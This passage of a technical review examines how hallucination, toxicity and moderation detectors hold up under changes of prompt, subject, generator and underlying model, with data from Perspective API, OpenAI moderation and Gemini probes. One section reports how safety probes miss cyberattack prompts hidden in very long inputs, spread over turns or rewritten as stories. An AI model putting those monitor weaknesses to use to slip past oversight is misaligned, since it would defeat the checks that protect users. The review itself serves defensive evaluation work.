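The lowest result in the full table is 0.307, for the probe trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench. This is too far below 0.5 to be chance, and reversing the probe's scores would raise it to 0.693. A probe that learned nothing useful from RAGTruth still assigns arbitrary scores. If HaluBench's two classes differ strongly in something simple, such as length or style, those scores can correlate with the difference in either direction. An operator can't tell which direction without labels from the new dataset.

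### The same questions under different prompts

A much milder change is to reword the prompt and leave the model and the type of question as they are. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each trivia question six times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then asked these again in four styles:

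- with an instruction to be truthful
- in the voice of a persona, such as a nervous student
- with typos and a story about a student who only needs to pass a test
- with ordinary requests for help

The models now got 3% to 14% of the questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and style. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

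Simhi and colleagues trained a linear probe on one style to separate these errors from correct answers, then tested it on the others. Its accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the accuracy of a probe trained on the test style.

They consider this surprising because different styles produce errors on different questions. For each pair of styles, they divided the number of questions a model got wrong in both by the number it got wrong in at least one, and obtained values from 0.29 to 0.47. But if the two lists of errors are equally long, 45% to 64% of the questions on one are also on the other. The probe may therefore have seen some of the test questions during training. The result still suggests that a company can reword its system prompt without retraining its detector, at least for short factual answers.

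### New subjects

Azaria and Mitchell always tested their probes on a topic absent from training, and accuracy with Llama 2-7b ranged from 69% to 92%. That range doesn't show how much the change of topic lowered accuracy, because some topics are harder than others for any detector.

*From Detection to Diagnosis* shows how large such differences can be. The 2026 paper, *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), gives results for Lynx-8B, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a source supports an answer. Lynx is not an embedding-based detector, but it is a single detector tested on all six parts of HaluBench:

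| Part of HaluBench | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| CovidQA | 97.7 |
| PubMedQA | 88.4 |
| HaluEval | 87.0 |
| FinanceBench | 74.3 |
| DROP | 64.8 |
| RAGTruth | 60.3 |

GPT-4o created the errors in CovidQA, PubMedQA, FinanceBench and DROP by altering correct answers, so that method can't explain the 33-point gap between CovidQA and DROP. The gap may come from the kind of reasoning required, since DROP questions often require comparing or counting things in a passage. A detector may therefore transfer better between two subjects that need the same kind of check than between two kinds of question about the same subject.

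*Grounding Probes*, *PARALLAX* and *ExpGuard* (a 2026 study of harmful content) cover only English. A company with users in several languages would need a labelled sample in each language before relying on these papers' scores.

### From online comments to chatbots

Developers originally built Detoxify and Google's Perspective to find toxic comments on websites. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these and other detectors on several datasets, including ToxicChat, a 2023 collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot, and the paper's own test set of 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

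| Detector | OpenAI's moderation dataset | ToxicChat | Specialist prompts | Specialist responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 68.4 | 31.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 70.5 | 28.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 79.0 | 25.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| WildGuard | 72.0 | 70.7 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard | 77.3 | 74.7 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

The three older tools do well on OpenAI's dataset but lose more than half their F1 on ToxicChat. F1 also depends on how common toxic texts are, so it is unclear how much of that drop reflects worse detection. The base rate can't explain the gap between the older tools and WildGuard, which scored 70.7 on the same ToxicChat messages. The older tools' thresholds may explain part of that gap, as they did for OpenAI's service in Zheng and colleagues' comparison.

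The near-zero scores on specialist texts have a different cause. These texts are politely worded, and only someone who knows the field would see the harm. One example is a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so this is a request for help in misleading investors or regulators. A toxicity detector would not be expected to flag it. The definition of "bad" changed along with the subjects, and the new definition alone could explain these scores.

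ExpGuard, Choi and colleagues' detector, is a language model with 7 billion parameters. About a third of its 56,653 training examples come from the three specialist fields. The paper emphasises that ExpGuard beats WildGuard by 15.3 points on specialist responses, but ExpGuard beats the best competitor, a version of Aegis-Guard, by only 5.5 points.

Choi and colleagues also retrained ExpGuard without the specialist examples. Its F1 fell from 93.3 to 85.3 on specialist prompts, but only from 92.7 to 92.0 on specialist responses. Training data from the right field therefore helps a detector for prompts, but it can't account for most of ExpGuard's lead on responses.

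Similarities between the detector's training and test data probably explain more of its performance. Choi and colleagues used an older model, Mistral-7B, to write compliant answers and a newer one, Gemma-3-27B, to write refusals. If the test responses came from the same two models, a detector could do well by telling the models' styles apart.

The same three language models labelled the training and test data. People with banking experience reviewed the financial test labels and rarely disagreed, with a kappa of 0.98 for responses. But they were checking existing labels, which tends to raise agreement, and no experts checked the medical or legal labels. Some labels are debatable, such as "harmful" for a legal prompt about how to question potential jurors to exclude those with diverse viewpoints.

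### Text from other generators

A Grounding Probe takes the finished text as input, so it can be applied to any model's answers, but it could depend on the style of the models in its training data. RAGTruth's training and test sets contain answers from the same six generators, so the ordinary test can't detect this dependence.

Rathmayr and colleagues therefore retrained the probe with one generator left out, tested it on that generator, and compared it with a probe trained on the same number of examples, including some from that generator. Leaving a generator out raised AUROC by an average of only 0.002 to 0.004 across the six generators, depending on the observer.

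This comparison had two weaknesses, and the researchers ran a further experiment for each:

- RAGTruth has an answer from all six generators to every prompt. The probe had therefore already seen other models' answers to the test prompts. With those prompts removed from training, AUROC fell by 0.003 on average, and the change for individual generators ranged from −0.018 to +0.013.
- Keeping the training set the same size also changes how many answers from the other generators it contains. That change alone was worth 0.001. After the researchers subtracted it, the effect of leaving a generator out was +0.001, with a range of −0.011 to +0.013.

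The reported drop in AUROC on an unseen generator is at most about 0.02. This is good evidence for the six models tested, but they aren't independent examples, because three are versions of Llama 2 in different sizes and two are OpenAI models. With Llama-2-13B left out, the probe could still learn from the smaller and larger versions. Only Mistral-7B had no closely related model in the training data. A stricter test would leave out a whole model family at once.

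Detection performance depends much more on which generator produced the text than on whether that generator appeared in training. Even with all six generators in the training data, the largest probe's AUROC ranges from 0.811 on GPT-4 to 0.916 on Llama-2-13B. For an operator, whether its own model's errors are as hard to detect as GPT-4's therefore matters more than the 0.02 AUROC lost by leaving that model out of training.

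Faithfulness detectors transfer well between generators, which makes sense because whether a source supports a sentence doesn't depend on which generator wrote it. Factual errors are more specific to a model. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer. The overlap between the questions they got wrong was only 0.09 to 0.16, compared with 0.29 to 0.47 between prompt styles on the same scale. A probe that has learned which questions one model gets wrong will therefore be much less useful for predicting another model's errors. They also found that a probe trained on a generic dataset detected a model's errors less well than one trained on that model's own answers.

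Obeso and colleagues' probes for invented names and dates performed almost as well on text from other models. The probes judged each name or date as it appeared in the answer, so they could use the knowledge stored in the model processing the text to tell whether the detail was right.

### Can an outside model do better?

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, asked whether a model's own hidden states are the best place to look for its errors. They trained classifiers to find the first token of each hallucinated passage, and compared those that used the generator's hidden states with those that used the hidden states of another model reading the same text.

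The main test used answers from Mistral-7B, with the much smaller SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) as the observer. The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about 0.005, the share of tokens that start a hallucination. The best classifier on SmolLM2's hidden states scored 0.242, and the best on Mistral's own scored 0.221.

That difference is too small to mean much. The test data contained only 57 tokens that started a hallucination, and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier with only one random seed. Two of the five classifier designs did better with Mistral's own hidden states. They describe the evidence as preliminary. The small observer model seems to have done about as well as the generator itself, which would already be useful to a company that pays to use a closed model.

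The experiment also provides little evidence about transfer to new generators, because Gupta and Buscaldi appear to have trained each classifier on labelled text from the same generator they tested it on. They varied the model that read the text, whereas the experiments on RAGTruth varied the generator.

None of these experiments includes text from a generator released in 2026. RAGTruth's six generators date from 2023, and Gupta and Buscaldi's have at most 7 billion parameters. The only 2026 model in their study, Gemma 4, served as an observer. *PARALLAX* includes newer generators, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 from 2025, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a separate probe for each one. The 0.02 limit may hold for current models, but a company that uses one would have to check this on its own outputs.

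### What makes transfer easier

A shared labelling rule seems to help more than a shared subject. BeaverDam, the moderation model trained on BeaverTails, illustrates this well. In Choi and colleagues' tests, it had the highest F1 of any detector on BeaverTails responses but did much worse on most other datasets:

| Test set | BeaverDam | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 89.9 | 84.1 |
| Safe-RLHF | 72.1 | 64.2 |
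| Aegis 2.0 | 72.2 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard's test set | 63.4 | 75.8 |
| HarmBench | 58.4 | 86.3 |

All five datasets contain harmful and harmless answers to users' requests, but they differ in what they count as harmful and in how their creators collected the answers. BeaverDam beats WildGuard only on BeaverTails and Safe-RLHF, which came from overlapping groups of researchers. WildGuard has a similar advantage on its own project's test set. A company that compared the two detectors on BeaverTails alone would pick BeaverDam, which does worse on most of the other datasets.

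Even on the same dataset, the same detector can get different scores in different papers. WildGuard's F1 on Safe-RLHF is 64.2 here but was 84.0 in Xuan and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because the two groups sampled the dataset differently. Such differences make it hard to compare transfer results between papers. *OpenHalDet* (2026) tries to reduce the problem for hallucination detectors by generating, labelling and scoring answers in the same way for every method.

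The form of the input matters too. Rathmayr and colleagues got far worse results on RAGTruth from probes trained on a much larger set of answers without source passages. They also cite HalluRAG, whose probes for retrieval-augmented answers performed much worse on another dataset, even though the task was similar.

The kind of error is probably the hardest to match, because an operator often doesn't know in advance what errors a model will make. Simhi and colleagues found that when their models erred on questions they could answer, 9% to 43% of the errors were made with high certainty. Detectors based on uncertainty performed well on average but missed many of these high-certainty errors. Linear probes were more consistent, and improved when the researchers raised the share of high-certainty errors in the training data to 65%. A detector may need to be trained on examples of the errors that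 matter most, even if those are a minority in ordinary data.

### Why the threshold may have to change

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks outputs. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but many more outputs can cross a fixed threshold.

Suppose that a detector's scores, before the sigmoid, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both classes. Good outputs average 0 and bad ones 1.8, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. The operator sets the threshold at 1.28 to flag 10% of good outputs. The company then switches to a new generator, whose style moves all the scores up or down by 0.8:

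| Scores on the new generator | AUROC | Good outputs flagged | Bad outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.90 | 10% | 70% |
| 0.8 higher | 0.90 | 32% | 91% |
| 0.8 lower | 0.90 | 2% | 39% |

Simhi and colleagues found a shift of this kind in a simpler score, the probability that a model assigns to the first token of its answer. About 20% of wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5 in the basic version of Mistral-7B, and at least 0.9 in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. A rule that flags answers scoring below 0.5 would therefore catch about 80% of the basic version's errors, but a noticeably smaller share of the fine-tuned version's.

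A change in how common errors are also matters, even if the scores within each class stay the same. If a detector is well calibrated on data where a share π of outputs are bad, and that share changes to π′, its probability p should become p′:

ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = ln[p / (1 − p)] + ln[π′ / (1 − π′)] − ln[π / (1 − π)]

In RAGTruth's test set, 34.9% of responses contain hallucinations. For a generator that hallucinates in 10% of its responses, correcting for the lower rate turns a score of 0.5 into a probability of 0.17. A response would need a score of about 0.83 to have a 50% probability of containing a hallucination.

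This helps explain why Rathmayr and colleagues' default threshold works well on the whole test set, where its F1 is within 0.006 of the best any threshold could achieve, but badly on the two OpenAI models. They warn that the threshold is even further off on HaluEval, where they report only AUROC.

Choosing a new threshold takes far fewer labels than training a new detector, because the operator has to estimate only one number. If the operator sets the threshold to flag 20 of 200 good outputs from the new generator, the false positive rate on further outputs will usually be between about 6% and 14%. To measure how many errors the detector catches at that threshold, the operator also needs labelled bad outputs, which are harder to collect when the new generator makes few mistakes.

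## Detectors in service and changes to the underlying model

Updating a detector, or the model that supplies its embeddings, can also shift its scores. A company that rents its detector may never hear about the update. Most papers test a detector once, on one fixed version, so evidence on this problem has to come largely from long-running services, of which Perspective API is the best documented.

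### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free online service. A user sends a short text and receives a score between 0 and 1 for each of six attributes, including toxicity, insult and threat. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions to annotators were looser, and a comment could be labeled toxic for rudeness alone. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. It covers 18 languages, and its training data contains 38 million records.

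Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such texts in real traffic are toxic. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation doesn't mention. Many chatbot answers are longer, and an insult after that point would have no effect on the score.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are critiques, and 83 compare it with other detectors. The remaining 140 use it as a measuring instrument: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to evaluate language model outputs. Some of these uses go well beyond rude comments. In one study of political incivility in tweets by members of Congress, Perspective's F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

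Hartmann and colleagues worry mainly that developers filter training text with Perspective and then use it to grade the finished model, so the grade can't reveal Perspective's own errors.

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, with good reason, since new slurs and coded insults keep appearing. But it didn't announce every update and gave users no way to request an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke toxic continuations. Its creators had scored it before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023, changes in the detector reduced the number of prompts rated toxic from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop,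 but the two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

Changes to a detector matter more when a comparison mixes scores from different versions, as researchers do in practice. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, scored each model's outputs when the model was added and did not update the scores afterward. Rescoring all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM had been running for about six months, changed the measured share of toxic outputs for 13 of them, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

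The effect on research into reducing toxicity was larger. UDDIA, a method published a few months earlier, had an expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts) of 33.2%. Rescoring the same continuations gave 23.6%. Anyone who compared a new method's scores from the updated model with UDDIA's published ones could have credited the new method with an improvement of almost ten points that came from Jigsaw's update.

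Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with migration. After that date nobody can rescore old texts with it, so results from 2021 and 2027 will never be on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of a replacement can compare it with Perspective on those texts, but they can't use the published scores to score new ones.

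### OpenAI's moderation classifiers

OpenAI's moderation service is an obvious replacement, since it is also free. Users can call its model by the name "omni-moderation-latest" or request a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which is listed on OpenAI's reference page *Moderations*. Hartmann and colleagues object that the service has the same flaw because OpenAI can change the model behind the "latest" name, but this applies only to users who call the model by that name. Those users must watch for changes. *Moderation*, an unofficial copy of OpenAI's guide, includes a warning that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and that rules based on its scores may need recalibration.

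OpenAI built its current moderation model on GPT-4o, and *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the model's scores as calibrated probabilities. OpenAI has published little about the training data, but it has disclosed that it added 69,000 synthetic examples for an earlier version. It made some of them by filling templates with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. The area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers*. False alarms on good answers remain possible, and OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, cautions that a refusal can itself trigger a flag.

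Classifiers of this kind are trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a written policy, but not on the policy itself. If the company changes its policy, it has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two language models with downloadable weights that take the policy as input along with the text and reason about whether the text breaks it. A company using these models can change its policy by editing the document, without retraining.

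The 120-billion-parameter model did no better than the 20-billion-parameter one on public data. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), both have an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, and the smaller model scores slightly higher on ToxicChat, at 79.9% against 79.3%. The report does not include false positive rates. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform these models.

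Reasoning about every output takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the outputs they flag to Safety Reasoner. These classifiers need high recall because Safety Reasoner never reviews what they miss, but many false alarms are acceptable.

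*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 moderation systems from 17 developers, also supports keeping small classifiers. The best specialised systems caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, about the same as the best general language models, and the typical specialised system was about five times faster. The test left out borderline texts, so real traffic would be harder for both kinds of system.

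### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues report the errors of their cyberattack probes in much more detail, though only for prompts. Their small training set contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The table compares the probe they selected with a linear probe that averages over all tokens and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a judge.

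| Test set | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
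| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe misses nearly every attack in a very long prompt. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, and at that length a one-sentence attack barely changes the mean. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Training on long prompts also works, but Kramár and colleagues found it raised the cost of training 22-fold. The same dilution could affect detectors that average over a long answer containing one bad sentence, although nobody has shown this for outputs close to that length.

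A false positive rate of 0.7% is low for a published detector, but it would still mean 7,000 flags per million harmless requests. This is one reason to have a language model check the uncertain cases. None of the test sets covers an update to Gemini itself, so the paper's results don't show how often Google has to retrain the probes.

### Why a head belongs to one embedding model

Each weight in a classifier head applies to one position in the embedding. If a new encoder produces vectors of a different length, the head can't run, and the operator will notice at once. A new encoder that produces vectors of the same length is more dangerous, because the head still produces scores that look normal.

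Suppose an encoder's vectors have only two numbers, the first for rudeness and the second for topic, and the head has weights (4, 0). A retrained encoder might store the same information in the opposite order. Distances and cosine similarities between texts would not change, so a search engine built entirely on the new encoder would work just as well. But the old head would now score topic instead of rudeness. Changing its weights to (0, 4) would fix this.

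The same holds for any rotation or reflection R of the embedding space:

(Rz)·(Rz′) = z·z′, but w·(Rz) = (Rᵀw)·z

The first equation means that similarities between texts don't change. The second means that applying the old head to the new embeddings gives the same result as applying a head with weights Rᵀw to the old embeddings, and those weights could point in any direction. Nothing in their training makes two separately trained encoders share the same R, even if both are excellent.

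Much smaller changes can also harm a detector. In Grounding Probes, an accidental change of numeric precision (the number of bits for each value) lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. A drop of 0.16 would take the best probe from 0.894 to about 0.73, roughly the score for knowing only which task a response belongs to. Rathmayr and colleagues now use 16-bit values for both training and detection, and haven't evaluated their released probes on compressed observers. An operator who compresses the observer to save memory should therefore retest or retrain the probe.

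### A simulation of model updates

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) claim in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a very small change in embeddings can reduce a toxicity detector to chance. They took a balanced sample of 10,000 Civil Comments texts, computed embeddings with two Qwen models, scaled every embedding to length 1 and trained logistic regression to detect toxicity. To imitate a model update, they then altered the test embeddings but kept the classifier unchanged. At a drift of 0.02, which they equate with a turn of about 1 degree, AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8.

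The geometry doesn't support the figure of 1 degree. Their main type of drift adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.02 to every one of 896 numbers. The length of the noise is then about:

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

Random noise in 896 dimensions is almost at right angles to the original vector, so it turns the vector by arctan(0.60), or about 31 degrees. A typical entry in a vector of length 1 with 896 entries is 0.033, so the noise changes it by about 60%, not 2%.

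They also tested two other kinds of drift, one that adds the same small vector to every embedding and one that partly rotates the space. The same value of σ means something very different in each:

| Type of drift | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in every number | 31° | 77° |
| One fixed vector added to every text | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Partial rotation | 1.8° | 13.5° |

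Sahoo and colleagues report that AUROC collapsed to between 0.46 and 0.52 with all three at the highest drift. For the fixed vector this is very hard to believe. Adding σv to every embedding changes every score by the same amount:

w·(z + σv) + b = (w·z + b) + σ(w·v)

A uniform shift like this leaves AUROC unchanged. The embeddings are then rescaled to length 1, but this changes their relative lengths by well under 1%. At worst, the operator would need a new threshold.

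The paper's own estimate doesn't predict a collapse, even for random noise. It puts the noise in a score at about 0.6, when a typical score before the sigmoid is about 1. If the scores are normally distributed, that would lower AUROC from 0.85 to about 0.81. A coding error could explain why three such different changes had nearly the same effect, and why the results barely changed when the drift grew several times larger. For example, the program may have standardised the original embeddings but not the altered ones. Rerunning the fixed-vector test would be a quick way to check this guess.

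They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxicity harder to detect, but they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a tuned model of 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result.

Sahoo and colleagues' warning about confidence is sounder. Logistic regression gives a confident prediction whenever w·z + b is far from zero, and it can't detect that z came from a different model. An operator who watches only average confidence could therefore miss a complete failure. But the experiment includes no real model update, and they list the size of drift in real updates as unknown.

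### Tests on real updates

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested real updates by training probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applying them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

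The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those in training and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another source. In a preliminary run, the reasoning models' embeddings of individual prompts had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with the originals (angles of 16 to 38 degrees). Real updates can therefore move embeddings about as far as Sahoo and colleagues' noise did at σ = 0.02 without harming the ranking. This is probably because fine-tuning moves similar texts in similar ways, whereas random noise moves each text separately.

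The threshold held up less well. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", the original probes at the default threshold flagged 29% to 42% on the original models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Checking only AUROC after the update would not have revealed this increase.

There is similar evidence for probes that detect false statements. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took probes trained on the base version of Mistral-7B and tested them on the instruction-tuned version. On statements about cities, they were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for probes trained on the tuned version. On Spanish-English translations, the base-model probes did better, at 88.8% against 84.1%.

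How well a probe works after the underlying model changes seems to depend on where its hidden states come from. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for a text's authorship lost little performance when moved between a base model and its final version if they used hidden states within the text. Probes that used the position where the model forms its answer lost more, and were close to useless for one model on one set of texts. This supports averaging hidden states over the response, as Grounding Probes do, though authorship is a different property from faithfulness.

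All of these successors started from the weights of the model on which the probe was trained, so they kept its coordinates. A probe will probably fail on a model trained from scratch, which doesn't share those coordinates. The tests also cover only hidden states, and a company that uses a hosted text encoder can't assume that the next version will be a small modification of the last.

### Keeping a detector working

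The simplest protection is to keep the model version fixed. An operator can request a dated model, or download an open one and run it unchanged, and should record the layer, numeric precision and input format along with the detector head. If the provider can withdraw the old version, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective, this only postpones the problem. A detector with a fixed text encoder is unaffected by the internals of a new generator, but the text it has to judge can still change.

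When the embedding model changes, retraining the head usually takes little compute, provided the operator has kept the labelled texts and not just their embeddings. Rathmayr and colleagues needed 14 to 50 minutes on one data-centre GPU to process 15,090 responses and fit a probe. With an unfamiliar observer model, the operator also has to search for the best layer. The existing labels, which account for most of the original expense, can be reused. The old texts are less suitable for retraining a probe on the generator's own hidden states, because the new generator didn't write them.

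An operator can detect changes by keeping a few hundred texts with their old scores and rescoring them regularly, which requires no labels. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks such as HELM, where any change in these texts' scores would mean rescoring every model. Regular rescoring would also have caught the silent failure that Sahoo and colleagues describe, since the scores of individual texts would have jumped even while average confidence looked normal.

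A change in scores doesn't show whether the detector has become better or worse. To find out, the operator needs fresh labels. With 100 good and 100 bad outputs, an AUROC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. This sample is large enough to detect a drop to 0.50 but far too small to detect a loss of 0.02. It has to include outputs that the detector passed as well as those it flagged, because flagged outputs alone reveal false alarms but no misses. Bad outputs are rare in most traffic, so the operator may want to label a larger share of the high-scoring outputs and correct for this in the calculation. Until those labels are ready, it is safer to run the old detector alongside the new one, if the provider still offers it.
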